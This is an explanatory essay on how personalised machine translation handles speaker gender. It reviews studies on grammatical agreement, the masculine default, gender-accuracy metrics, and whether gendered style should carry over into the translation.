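# Speaker gender in personalised machine translation: benefits, binary categories and the justification of social variables

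## What a translator needs to know about the speaker

Personalised machine translation adapts its output to facts about the speaker, the reader or the user. One of these is speaker gender, which is the gender that a system or study assigns to the person whose words it translates. The usual reason for wanting it is grammatical. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) uses the example "I am happy" to introduce the problem. In French, this becomes "je suis heureux" for a man and "je suis heureuse" for a woman. Similarly, the Italian translation of "I've never been there" ends in "stato" for a man and "stata" for a woman.

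A first-person English sentence usually doesn't show the speaker's gender. English marks gender on "he", "she" and a few nouns such as "actress", but not on "I", "happy" or "been". French and Italian are grammatical gender languages, in which adjectives, participles or verbs must often agree with a person's gender. A word that marks the person as feminine or masculine, such as "heureuse", is a gendered form. The number of gendered forms in a sentence depends on the language and the construction. For "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", spoken by a woman, *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) gives an Italian version with two, "nata" and "cresciuta". Its French version has only "née", because "j'ai grandi" is the same for every speaker. The gender of the person spoken to can matter too. In the Italian for "What did you expect it to feel like?", an example from *Gender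 Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024), the participle is "sentito" or "sentita" depending on the gender of "you".

The sentence "As a woman, I have never been there" states the speaker's gender, but most first-person sentences do not. When the gender is not stated, a human translator can find it in an earlier paragraph or a signature, or ask the author. A system that translates one sentence at a time has only the sentence itself.

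### Three things one variable can mean

A "gender" column in a dataset, with the values "male" and "female", can stand for at least three things. It may record the gendered forms that a person accepts, or it may record the person's gender identity. It may instead serve as a proxy for differences in style, if women and men on average favour different words or constructions.

In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) distinguished the gendered forms a speaker accepts from the speaker's gender identity. They labelled 2,294 TED speakers by noting the pronouns in each speaker's description on the TED website, and they state that the labels cover only the accepted forms. A speaker described as "she" may be a woman, or may be a non-binary person who is content with "she" in English. The feminine "stata" is a reasonable guess for the Italian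 in either case, but it remains a guess because nobody asked these speakers about Italian.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues studied grammatical forms and style together. They put a gender tag, a token such as FEMALE, in front of each English sentence. They expected the tag to improve agreement, but they also tried it on languages such as Finnish and Swedish, where a speaker's adjectives do not agree with the speaker's gender, to see whether it improved word choice.

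Of the three, grammar can require only the forms. French requires an ending on the adjective, whatever the speaker's reason for using that ending. Two people with the same identity can want different endings, and French grammar allows both. It doesn't require men and women to write in different styles, so either can correctly write "je pense" or "je crois". *EuroGEST* (2025), a project on gender stereotypes in multilingual models, makes the same distinction in its guidelines, which ask annotators to judge whether the morphology or grammar of a sentence must indicate a man or a woman, and to disregard whether the content sounds like something a man or a woman would say.

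Even the grammatical requirement to mark the speaker's gender depends on the wording. When Gaido and colleagues manually checked outputs that lacked the expected gendered word, only about a third were bad translations. The rest were fluent and accurate, but used either a synonym or a construction that needs no gender agreement. For a sentence about a skiing accident, the reference translation had "mi ha lasciato paralizzata" (left me paralysed, feminine), while the systems produced "mi paralizzò" (it paralysed me), which a speaker of any gender can use.

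A more recent example comes from *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026), which studies translation with free-text instructions. Without an instruction, its 27-billion-parameter model translated "I am glad that you agree" as "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", with the feminine ending in brackets. With an instruction to write a casual, sarcastic message between female friends, the same model produced "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement". The instruction specified the speaker's gender, but no word in the new translation depends on it.

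When the natural wording of a sentence marks the speaker's gender, a translator needs to know which forms the speaker accepts. Any further information about the speaker needs a justification other than grammar.

### How the systems work and how researchers score them

Statistical systems, the standard until the mid-2010s, built translations from short phrases, weighted by how often human translators had paired them with the source phrases. Neural systems instead use a network that predicts the translation word by word. In the classic design, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Large language models, which now lead the field, usually have only the decoder. They continue whatever text they receive, so a user can include instructions about the speaker or audience in the same prompt as the sentence.

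Speech translation systems have two designs. A cascade system transcribes the audio and then translates the transcript, which doesn't record pitch or other vocal properties. A direct system translates the audio itself, so it can use those properties, with good or bad results.

The standard scores of translation quality are poor at measuring whether a translation matches the speaker's gender. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation, so a wrong ending on one adjective barely changes the score. In MuST-SHE, the collection of TED sentences that Bentivogli and colleagues built to study gender in translation, words marked for the speaker's gender make up less than 3% of the total. COMET is a trained model that estimates quality. For French, Merx and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between COMET and human ratings, against 0.87 for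 a language model acting as judge. A text-based COMET model also has no information about the speaker's gender. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on 1,612 pairs of translations that differ only in whether the forms match the speaker. The widely used COMETKiwi scored the matching translation higher in 55% to 62% of pairs, depending on the language, where chance would give 50%. Two existing scores that take the audio as input were no better.

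For this reason researchers use gender accuracy. Gaido and colleagues start from a list of words that should carry the speaker's gender. They first compute term coverage, the share of those words that the system produced in either gender. Gender accuracy is the share of the produced words that have the correct gender. If a test contains 100 such words and a system produces 60 of them, 30 in the correct gender, coverage is 60% and gender accuracy is 50%. The paraphrases described above are not counted, which is fair to the system, but the score therefore describes only part of its output.

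A system can score well on translation quality and still get many gendered forms wrong. The text-only system in that 2020 study had the best BLEU score for Italian, but its average gender accuracy was 51%. It got 88% of the masculine forms right and 16% of the feminine ones.

### What happens when nobody supplies the gender

The split follows from how the systems produce text. When a system reaches the adjective in "je suis heureu-", it assigns each possible ending a probability learned from its training data and normally picks the more probable one. If it always does so, a 60% probability for "heureux" and 40% for "heureuse" will make that sentence masculine every time, not six times in ten. Men spoke 67% of the sentences in the English–French parliamentary corpus that Vanmassenhove and colleagues used, and, as expected, their system without tags wrote "je suis heureux" for a female speaker.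 The tendency to choose masculine forms when the source does not settle the gender is called the masculine default. The scores in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) indicate that it also occurs in speech translation.

Traditional Italian grammar prescribes an "inclusive masculine" for people of unknown gender, so a system that defaults to "stato" follows an established rule. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) describes the rule as still controversial. The rule justifies this default better for "a student must register" than for "I", because "I" refers to a definite person, and a woman speaking of herself in Italian says "sono stata" even when the listener cannot see her.

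The systems also don't apply the convention consistently. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) annotated TED sentences word by word and marked as ambiguous every person whose gender the English doesn't specify, which includes nearly every "I" and "you". Among those given a gender in the Italian translations, TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, made 215 (86%) masculine and 35 feminine. The older neural system mBART made 221 (88%) masculine and 29 feminine. In one sentence, "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct gave the same "you" a feminine adjective ("asciutta") and then a masculine one ("bravo"), which follows neither the inclusive masculine nor any other rule of Italian.

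Large commercial systems also favour masculine forms, at least for occupations. Basque has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she", so a translation from Basque into Spanish or French has to add gender. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, put 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various jobs through GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Google Translate and other systems, all of which favoured masculine forms. The researchers also compared the translations with labour statistics for the Basque Country and found that they partly reflect who does which job. The correlation between the gender of the translations and that of the workforce was highest for GPT-5 into Spanish, at 0.49. But housekeepers in the Basque Country are 96.5% women, and across the systems the Spanish translations used masculine forms for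 them about 24 times as often as that figure would predict.

### Separating the default from the use of context

A system may wrongly produce a masculine form because it ignored a clue in the sentence, or because there was no clue and it fell back on its masculine default. The second case matters for a speaker who says only "I am happy", but ordinary gender accuracy does not distinguish between the two cases.

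*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a benchmark of 3,888 English sentences about people in named occupations. It tests how systems translate the gender of the people mentioned, not the speaker's. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, March 2026) rearranged WinoMT to measure the two causes separately.

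Their minimal-pair accuracy measures whether a system uses the clues in a sentence. Each pair consists of two sentences that differ in one pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A pair counts as correct only if the system writes "la bibliotecaria" for "she" and "il bibliotecario" for "he". A system that always writes the masculine scores 50% on a balanced test by ordinary accuracy but 0% by minimal-pair accuracy.

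To measure a system's default, the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and adjusted the rest of the sentence. Neither gender is then the correct answer, so they counted how often each appeared. Prior bias is the masculine share, and the complementary feminine share, of the translations in which the software could detect a gender. "They" arguably still carries some information, since it can refer to several people or to a non-binary person, but it is about as neutral a test of the default as English allows.

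The March study compared three versions of one model on translation into Italian. Llama2, the general-purpose original, had a minimal-pair accuracy of 13.1% and a masculine prior of 85.3%. TowerBase, which is Llama2 trained further on monolingual text and translations, had almost the same figures (12.3% and 85.6%). TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks together with good responses. Its minimal-pair accuracy was 36.7% and its masculine prior was 75.2%. Accuracy on feminine forms rose from 23.3% for Llama2 to 52.0% for TowerInstruct, but accuracy on masculine forms fell from 80.8% to 72.9%, so some of the gain reflects a general shift from masculine to feminine forms.

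Earlier results seemed to show that instruction tuning makes a model both better at using context and less masculine by default. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up, supports only one of these two effects. It applies both measures to five models and four target languages. The table gives its results for Italian and Spanish. TowerInstruct is derived from Llama2, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are derived from Gemma2.

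| Model | Pairs solved, Italian | Masculine prior, Italian | Pairs solved, Spanish | Masculine prior, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 12.9% | 85.8% | 16.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 76.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% | 85.7% | 20.4% | 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 78.1% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 89.1% | 87.0% | 92.8% |

Every tuned model solves far more pairs than the model it came from, and this also holds for French and German. The prior fell in TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 but rose in TowerPlus, which is the best of the five models at using context and has the strongest masculine default.

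Manna and colleagues also identified which attention heads (small components that pass information between words) respond most to the pronoun, then switched off the top few, under 3% of the total. In the Italian sentences where TowerInstruct had correctly preferred the feminine article, it now preferred the masculine one 74% of the time. Where it had correctly preferred the masculine, it changed in fewer than 10% of cases. TowerPlus changed less often, in 27% of the feminine cases and 0.6% of the masculine ones. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These models therefore rely on the pronoun mainly to choose feminine forms, and usually still choose masculine ones without it.

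These results are limited because the models are small by current standards, at seven to nine billion parameters, and both studies use binary gender categories (male and female). Larger systems can make the same error. On 26 July 2026, ChatGPT gave the researchers "la governante", the feminine word for a housekeeper, for both "he" and "she", though this was one pair of sentences and not a measurement. The more important limit is that the sentences in both studies are about analysts and librarians, never about the speaker.

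Still, better use of context helps only when there is context. "I am happy" gives no indication of the speaker's gender, so a model like TowerPlus falls back on its prior. If its prior for occupations carries over to first-person sentences, it will use masculine forms around nine times in ten. The TED counts of Rescigno and colleagues suggest that something close to this happens with "I" and "you". The same model would probably write "heureuse" quite reliably if the prompt specified a female speaker. As models improve, more therefore depends on whether anyone supplies the speaker's gender, and on what exactly they supply.

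Researchers disagree about what a translator needs to know about the speaker, and they hold four main views. Some would preserve the speaker's gendered style, including word choice, because a translation that flattens it loses part of who the speaker is. Others would use the speaker's gender only for grammatical agreement, not for word choice. A third group distrusts the male/female variable because it leaves some people out and puts the rest in a category that may reveal little about them. A fourth group thinks speakers should choose the forms that a translation uses for them.

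## The case for carrying a speaker's gendered style into the translation

People who want a translation to keep the speaker's gendered style think that a good translation preserves the speaker's traits, that gender is one of them, and that ordinary systems obscure it.

In *Motivating Personality-aware Machine Translation*, Mirkin, Nowson and colleagues (2015) say they believe that people would understand a translated text better if it conveyed the author's traits. People write differently depending on their age, gender, education and personality. Studies cited in the paper found that readers can judge an unknown author's traits reliably without knowing which cues they are using. Some of these cues are small and specific to one language. For example, how often an English writer uses contractions such as "don't" is a marker of agreeableness, a standard personality trait, and even a human translator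 might not think to look for a French equivalent. If the cues disappear, readers of the translation know less about the author than readers of the original.

To test whether translation loses signs of an author's gender, the researchers used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled texts to predict the labels of new ones. Their Twitter data had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier trained on Spanish correctly identified the gender of 82.8% of Spanish authors. When the researchers translated the Spanish tweets into English and used a classifier trained on English, accuracy fell to 62.6%. It fell from 80.0% to 61.7% for Italian and from 67.6% to 53.2% for Dutch.

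Much of this loss may come from grammar rather than style. English drops most of the gendered forms in the Spanish and Italian tweets, and Mirkin and colleagues offer grammar as one explanation. Dutch is a fairer test because its word forms reveal little more about the author's gender than English ones do, but the drop there amounts to only about five of the 34 authors.

They also compared human and machine translations of English TED talks into French. The classifier scored 66.6% on the human translations and 62.7% on the machine ones. Both figures are poor, since three quarters of the speakers were men and always answering "male" would have scored about 75%. As a remedy, they tried training parts of the translation system separately on men's and women's talks, but this brought no significant gain in BLEU, the word-overlap score, possibly because they had too few talks by women.

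### Separate systems for men and women

Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016) tried the remedy again with more data in *Personalized Machine Translation*. They used TED talks and European Parliament speeches, and took the gender of the 3,586 members mostly from Wikidata, first names and photographs. They treated men and women as two "domains". In machine translation, a domain is a kind of text, such as medical or legal, and engineers use examples of it to adapt a system to it.

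Their systems were statistical. A phrase table lists the phrase pairs and their probabilities, and a separate language model scores how natural a string of words is in the target language. The system multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and outputs the candidate with the highest total. To set the weights, the software adjusts them until its output is as close as possible to the reference translations in a tuning set of a few thousand sentences.

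The ordinary system had one phrase table and one language model, and the researchers tuned it on 2,000 sentences by men and women together. The first personalised version had three of each, built from men's speech, women's speech and additional data. The researchers tuned this version once on men's sentences and once on women's, which gave two variants with the same parts but different weights. In the second version, each gender had its own phrase table and language model alongside a general pair. At test time, each sentence went through the variant for its speaker's gender.

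The researchers judged the translations by whether a classifier could recover the speaker's gender from them. They cut the text into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or roughly forty sentences of parliamentary speech. They used 370 chunks for each gender, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time. To limit the influence of topic, they gave the classifier only function words, such as "also" and "must", and sequences of three parts of speech. "Heureux" and "heureuse" both count simply as adjectives in these sequences, so the results reflect style and hardly at all gendered endings. This makes them a better test of this view than the Spanish and Italian tweets.

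The table gives the percentage of chunks for which the classifier chose the right gender.

| Data and direction | Original | Human translation | Ordinary system | Personalised, first version | Personalised, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, French to English | 81.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Parliament, English to French | 77.3 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| Parliament, German to English | 76.1 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 76.6 | 75.9 |
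| Parliament, English to German | 77.1 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| TED, English to French | 80.4 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 77.7 |

Personalisation raised the score in every row, and the researchers found all the gains statistically significant. From French to English, the rise from 77.6% to 81.4% means the classifier got about 28 more of the 740 chunks right. Any drop in BLEU was small. From French to English, the ordinary system scored 37.35 and both personalised versions scored 37.16. In the other rows, the personalised versions scored at most about 0.3 points lower.

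The human translations are a problem for this view. In all four parliamentary rows, they carry less of the gender signal than the ordinary system's output. Rabinovich and colleagues suggest that heavy editing of the proceedings and the translators' own habits may explain this. A defender can accept the result and reply that human translators weaken the signal too. But using the classifier's score to measure translation quality would rank the parliament's professional translators last, below a phrase-based system from 2016.

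### "Really" and "exactly"

In one example from the paper, a male speaker said in French that "propriété" is not "vraiment" the same thing as "appropriation". The human translator and the ordinary system translated "vraiment" as "really", while the personalised system used "exactly". In the English data, "really" is more frequent in women's speech and "exactly" is more typical of men, so the change made the sentence look more like a man's.

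It's hard to see how personalisation made the sentence more like this man's. He could have said "exactement" but didn't, so the system moved away from the word he chose and towards one that men in the corpus tend to choose. Both systems also made a much worse mistake, which personalisation didn't fix. They translated both French nouns as "ownership", which loses the distinction he was making between them.

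A second example is more favourable to the method. A woman said in German that she held something to be necessary ("halte ich es auch für notwendig"). The human translator wrote "consider", the ordinary system "believe" and the personalised system "think", which is more typical of women in the data. All three are acceptable, so the gender label only affected the choice between good translations. A defender could say that a system has to choose one anyway, and may as well choose the word that the speaker's group favours. This is sensible if the speaker resembles the group. But if that choice were usually right, one might expect personalised output to agree with the human translations more often, and BLEU did not rise. This isn't decisive, since BLEU would not reward a system for restoring a signal that the human translators lost.

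The phrase "preserving gender traits" is also ambiguous, since it could mean keeping the source language's markers of gender or using the target language's, and these can require opposite choices. In original English speeches in the parliament, "must" is typical of men. In English translated from French, it is typical of women, because French women in the parliament favour "doit" and "doivent". A system that translates a Frenchwoman's "doit" as "must" keeps her word but makes her sound like a man by the standards of the English speeches. Replacing "must" with something that English-speaking women say more often would avoid this, but the translation would be further from what she said. Rabinovich and colleagues found that both human and machine translations mostly keep the source language's markers.

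### What the classifier measures

The design has a flaw that could account for some of the gain. Men's and women's sentences went through different variants of the system, and the researchers then trained the classifier on part of that output and tested it on the rest. A classifier can do well on such a test by recognising the variant instead of the speaker's gender. Translation software does leave recognisable traces. *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021) cites work by Caliskan and Greenstadt that identified the translation engine from the translated text alone. One could check for this problem by splitting the speakers into two random groups, tuning a variant for each and seeing how well a classifier separates the two outputs. The 2016 paper reports no such control.

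Michel and Neubig (2018), in *Extreme Adaptation for Personalized Neural Machine Translation*, used a cleaner test. They adapted a neural system to each of about 1,800 speakers instead of to two genders. They trained a classifier to recognise speakers from human translations, then applied it to the systems' output. It recognised speakers more easily in the adapted output than in the ordinary output. So a system can carry over some of what distinguishes a speaker, though with TED speakers part of that is the topic of the talk.

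Even a clean test measures only how recognisable a trait is, and a translation can make a trait too recognisable. In German-to-English translation, the first personalised version scored 76.6%, slightly above the 76.1% for the German originals. This difference may mean nothing, since scores in different languages are only roughly comparable. But the method cannot distinguish between restoring a speaker's style and exaggerating it.

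A more recent experiment shows that a translation can score well on style even when it makes little sense. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models translate novels in the manner of a particular human translator, using 20 examples of that translator's work. Their method, steering, changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. At moderate strength, the output moved towards the desired style and COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, stayed about the same. At very high strength, a classifier rated almost all of the output for some languages as human in style, although much of the text was incoherent or meaningless.

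Classifiers also pick up differences that people hardly notice. In the same study, classifiers told two human translators and a machine apart with an average accuracy of 86%. Two people given the simpler task of saying whether paragraphs of *Pinocchio* came from a human or a machine were right about 60% of the time. This matters because the argument for carrying gendered style into a translation is about readers. Mirkin and colleagues listed how native speakers perceive an author's traits among their open questions, but Rabinovich and colleagues did not investigate it. They did not ask readers whether the personalised version sounded more like the speaker, or ask speakers whether they welcomed it.

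Some speakers might prefer to lose the signs of their gender in translation. In *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this loss to protect privacy. They translated English Yelp reviews into another language and back to make the author's gender harder to infer. A gender classifier's F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 87.9 to between 72 and 82 out of 100, depending on the intermediate language. Positive reviews usually stayed positive, and negative ones negative.

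### Ordinary systems impose a style too

Defenders can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a system that has no information about the speaker still has to choose between "really" and "exactly", and its choice reflects whoever wrote its training data. Giving everyone the average style of that data is not obviously better than giving a speaker the average style of men.

Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, looked for this effect in Google Translate, Bing and DeepL. They took about 400 reviews from the site Trustpilot in each of five languages, with men and women in nearly equal numbers and ages in proportion to the population. They translated the Dutch, French, German and Italian reviews into English, and the English ones into the other four languages. They applied age and gender classifiers, trained on about 5,000 original reviews per language,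 to both the originals and the translations. Their principle was that one "would not translate a person to seem differently gendered".

The share of reviews attributed to women fell most for German. The German classifier attributed 48% of the originals to women, close to the true 50%. The English classifier attributed 37% of Google's English translations to women, and 35% of those from Bing and DeepL. For Italian, the share fell from 47% to 37% with Google, 43% with Bing and 36% with DeepL. It fell by two to five points for Dutch and hardly changed for French. Translation also made the reviewers seem older, mainly because the classifier put too many of them in their fifties.

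Hovy and colleagues conclude that the systems make people sound older and more male, and they think biased training data is the likely cause. Their results for English reviews only partly fit this conclusion. The reviews became more "male" in Dutch and Italian, but the classifier attributed 58% or 59% of each system's German output to women. Translated text may have its own peculiarities, which classifiers trained only on original reviews could associate with one gender or the other. Human translations of the same reviews would have helped to distinguish this effect from bias in the training data, but the study had none. Grammar may also play a part in Italian. The classifiers used sequences of two to six letters, which include endings such as the "-o" of "stanco" (tired, masculine), so a system that defaults to masculine forms could make an author look male without any change of style.

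The classifiers were also weak, with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.66 for gender. "Sound" in the title refers to what a classifier predicted, because the study did not ask human readers. The study is better evidence that commercial systems alter the statistical profile of a text than that a German woman sounds like a man to English readers.

Large language models appear to have a similar effect when they edit text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini polish English texts by people whose traits they knew. The meaning stayed largely the same, but the F1 for predicting the author's gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623, where chance is 0.495. The prediction errors leaned towards "male" and older age groups. The study tested rewriting within English, using models that are now old, so it supports the reply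 only by analogy. The researchers also see both harm and benefit in losing these cues, because the cues help people who study identity or mental health as well as people who want to profile or discriminate.

So a system without a gender label still imposes a style. That is a reason to check what the style is and to keep translations closer to the source. It's a weaker reason to add a label, because separate variants for men and women would each still impose an average style. The man who said "vraiment" would have got a better translation from a system that gave more weight to that word.

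### Taking the style from the text

Later work on style in translation has largely gone in that direction. In *SAMAS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models translate literature correctly but blandly. Their system converts a passage into a sequence of word lengths and computes 81 numbers that describe its rhythm. It uses these to choose which specialised steps the translation needs, such as one for metaphor or one for cadence. It uses no demographic information about the author. Human evaluators compared its output with that of five other systems, including GPT-5, and preferred its style in every comparison. Word length is a crude stand-in for style, and the researchers set the system's thresholds on 200 passages by only two novelists, Faulkner and Hemingway. However, they did ask people to judge the style, which the gender experiments never did.

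It is less clear how well current models keep an author's voice without such help. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026), which compares emotion in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* and in Italian translations of it, calls the question underexplored. It found that how far human correction could restore the author's voice depended heavily on the quality of the initial machine translation.

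Translating with a label, an older idea still in use, has become much easier. Rabinovich and colleagues had to build and tune separate variants, whereas a user can now describe the speaker in a line of a prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition*, Tan, Kwan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the personality labels of English authors and had it translate their texts into French, Malay, Japanese and Chinese, to produce training data for programs that recognise personality. They ask whether this adds hints of the label to the translation, and the same worry applies to gender. If a model is told that the author is a woman and its translation sounds like a woman's, the style may come from her text or from what the model associates with women, and a classifier's output can't show which.

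Grammar provides a stronger basis for the argument. Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite both the 2015 and 2016 papers and agree that translation partly loses an author's traits. They then turn to agreement errors, which they regard as one of the most observable consequences of the missing information.

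## The case for supplying speaker gender to get the grammar right

Supplying a speaker's gender only for grammar is a much smaller proposal than carrying over a gendered style. When the target language requires a gendered form, the system would use the speaker's known gender instead of guessing.

When a system doesn't know the speaker's gender, it usually guesses masculine, so women gain most from supplying it. Suppose a system chooses masculine forms nine times in ten. It will be right for 90% of adjectives describing male speakers and 10% of those describing female speakers. If someone supplies the correct gender and the system follows it 95% of the time, accuracy rises by five points for men and 85 for women. But if the supplied gender is wrong for one man in ten, accuracy for men falls to about 86%, which is worse than with the masculine default.

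Vanmassenhove and colleagues regard correct gender as basic politeness and call the masculine default discrimination against half the population. Elaraby, Tawfik and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic*, are more concerned with comprehension, and cite an experiment in which gender agreement errors slowed readers of Spanish by 500 to 700 milliseconds. Neither reason depends on women and men having different styles.

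### Four ways to supply the gender

The simplest method is to put a gender tag in front of each English sentence, as Vanmassenhove and colleagues did in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". They matched speeches from the European Parliament to records of the members' gender, then trained a neural system on the tagged English and its translations. The network processes the tag as another word. In the training data, the French feminine "heureuse" appears more often after FEMALE than after MALE, so the network learns to make feminine endings more likely after that tag. To translate a new sentence, the user adds the speaker's tag. The method needs a large corpus with a known speaker for every sentence, and the researchers published such corpora for 20 language pairs.

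Film subtitles don't come with records of who is speaking, so Elaraby and colleagues wrote rules to identify the speaker's gender from the Arabic side of an English–Arabic subtitle collection. When an adjective follows the Arabic for "I", its ending shows which gender the translator gave the speaker. Some Arabic forms are ambiguous, and one spelling can mean "I became", "you became" or "she became", so the rules also check which pronoun the English sentence uses. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, the rules found about half of the cases that revealed the speaker's gender. Their male labels were correct 92% of the time, and their female labels were always correct.

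The rules labelled 900,000 of 4 million sentence pairs. The researchers trained a system on the whole collection, then continued training it on the labelled pairs, with the speaker's gender added as a word at the end of each English sentence. This second stage, called adaptation, worked best when each adjustment to the network was a tenth of its original size. With full-sized adjustments, BLEU fell by 0.38 points overall. Finally, they listed a few English patterns that usually require a gendered form in Arabic, such as "I am" followed by an adjective, and sent only sentences matching a pattern to the adapted system.

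In *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*, Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019) used a method that requires no training. They put a phrase such as "She said to them:" before the English sentence and sent the result to Google Translate. Neural systems can often link "she" to the following "I", so the verb after "I" becomes feminine in Hebrew. The phrase also indicates that the speaker is addressing several people. The researchers then deleted the translated phrase, which was easy because punctuation separated it from the rest in 99.8% of their examples.

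The fourth method is for direct speech translation. Gaido and colleagues started from a strong English-to-Italian and English-to-French system and adapted it in two ways, using TED talks labelled by the speaker's pronouns. They left out the few speakers described as "they", partly because the reference translations had no neutral forms. Their "multi-gender" system is one model that receives a gender tag with the audio. The best version puts the tag in place of the decoder's usual start signal. Their "specialised" systems are two copies of the original model, one trained further on women's talks and the other on men's, and the operator chooses which copy receives each speaker's audio.

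### What the BLEU scores can support

Vanmassenhove and colleagues compared translation systems with and without speaker gender tags for ten target languages. In five of these, adjectives or verb forms can agree with the speaker's gender. The other five lack this agreement, so their results show whether the tag helps without it.

| Target language | Agreement with the speaker | BLEU without tag | BLEU with tag | Difference |
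|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | yes | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44 (significant) |
| Italian | yes | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29 (significant) |
| Portuguese | yes | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Greek | yes | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | yes | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
| Danish | no | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31 (significant) |
| Dutch | no | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |
| German | no | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Swedish | no | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
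| Finnish | no | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47 (significant) |

The average difference is about +0.12, but it falls to −0.03 without French. The languages with agreement did better as a group, as the grammatical argument predicts, but Danish, which has no agreement endings to correct, gained slightly more than Italian. Two neural systems trained on the same data usually score a little differently because training begins from random values. The researchers trained only one system of each kind per language, so a statistically significant difference of 0.3 could still come from the training run rather than the tag.

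The French gain is much larger. The researchers expected it to be greatest for women, because the untagged system would more often get their forms wrong. But the tag added 1.13 points on a test set of men's sentences and 1.22 on a set of women's sentences, a negligible difference. When they used only sentences with a first-person singular pronoun, men gained 0.66 and women 1.25, which fits that expectation better. The tag corrected the untagged system's "heureux" for a woman and its "vice-présidente" for a man. The tagged system still made some errors, such as using the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman.

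Agreement can't easily explain why men gained nearly as much as women overall, since the default already favoured men's forms. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that parliamentary speech contains few first-person sentences, so better endings would barely raise BLEU scores. They infer that part of the gain comes from gendered word choice. Their main example is "pense" (think) and "crois" (believe). In the French data, "crois" is the 303rd most frequent word for men and the 373rd for women, while "pense" ranks almost the same for both, at 151st and 153rd. Because "crois" expresses more confidence than "pense", they connect this difference with earlier research that found women's speech less assertive.

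These ranks describe the corpus, not the tag's effect on the translations. The researchers could have translated the same sentences once with each tag and counted how often "crois" appeared, but they report no such test. They found their examples of better word choice by looking for sentences where the two systems' BLEU scores differed most. Any two separately trained systems will word some sentences differently, so this search would turn up such examples even if the tag had no effect. In one example, the tagged system matched the reference with "plusieurs remarques" (several remarks) while the other wrote "un nombre de commentaires" (a number of comments), and neither phrase has an obvious connection to gender.

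The languages without agreement offer a better test, because the tag can help there only through word choice. If gendered word choice were a general source of gains, the tag should have improved those translations, but four of the five scores fell. French might still be an exception, but BLEU can't show whether it is, because a matching word raises the score equally whether the match comes from agreement, the speaker's style or chance variation in training.

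The gains from the next two methods look larger, but speaker gender explains only part of them. On the 300 test sentences that matched the patterns of Elaraby and colleagues, BLEU rose from 20.04 to 22.18. But in a random sample of 1,000 subtitle sentences, the Arabic depended on the speaker's gender in only 4.6% and on the listener's in 48.4%, with some overlap. The Arabic verb in "you are playing" changes with the listener's gender, whereas mostly adjectives change with the speaker's. Most of the two-point gain therefore probably came from the listener's gender.

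Moryossef and colleagues tested their phrases on 1,244 sentences from a show by the comedian Sarah Silverman. Google Translate scored 18.67 without a phrase and 20.97 with "She said to them:", a gain of 2.3 points. "I said:", which gives no gender, raised the score by 1.17, perhaps because the word "said" leads to more conversational translations. Adding "to them" added another 0.39, and changing "I" to "She" added the remaining 0.74. Even "He said to them:", which gives the wrong gender for Silverman, scored 0.83 above the plain translation.

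Their count of Hebrew verb forms is more direct evidence. The plain translation used far fewer feminine verbs after "I" than the human subtitles did. Adding "I said" before the text left the share of feminine verbs about the same, "He said" lowered it, and "She said" brought it close to that of the subtitles. The method was less reliable in a trial with one sentence in each of ten languages. Six sentences were correct for both genders, but the Portuguese, Russian and Catalan ones stayed masculine after "She said", and the Czech one was feminine even after "He said".

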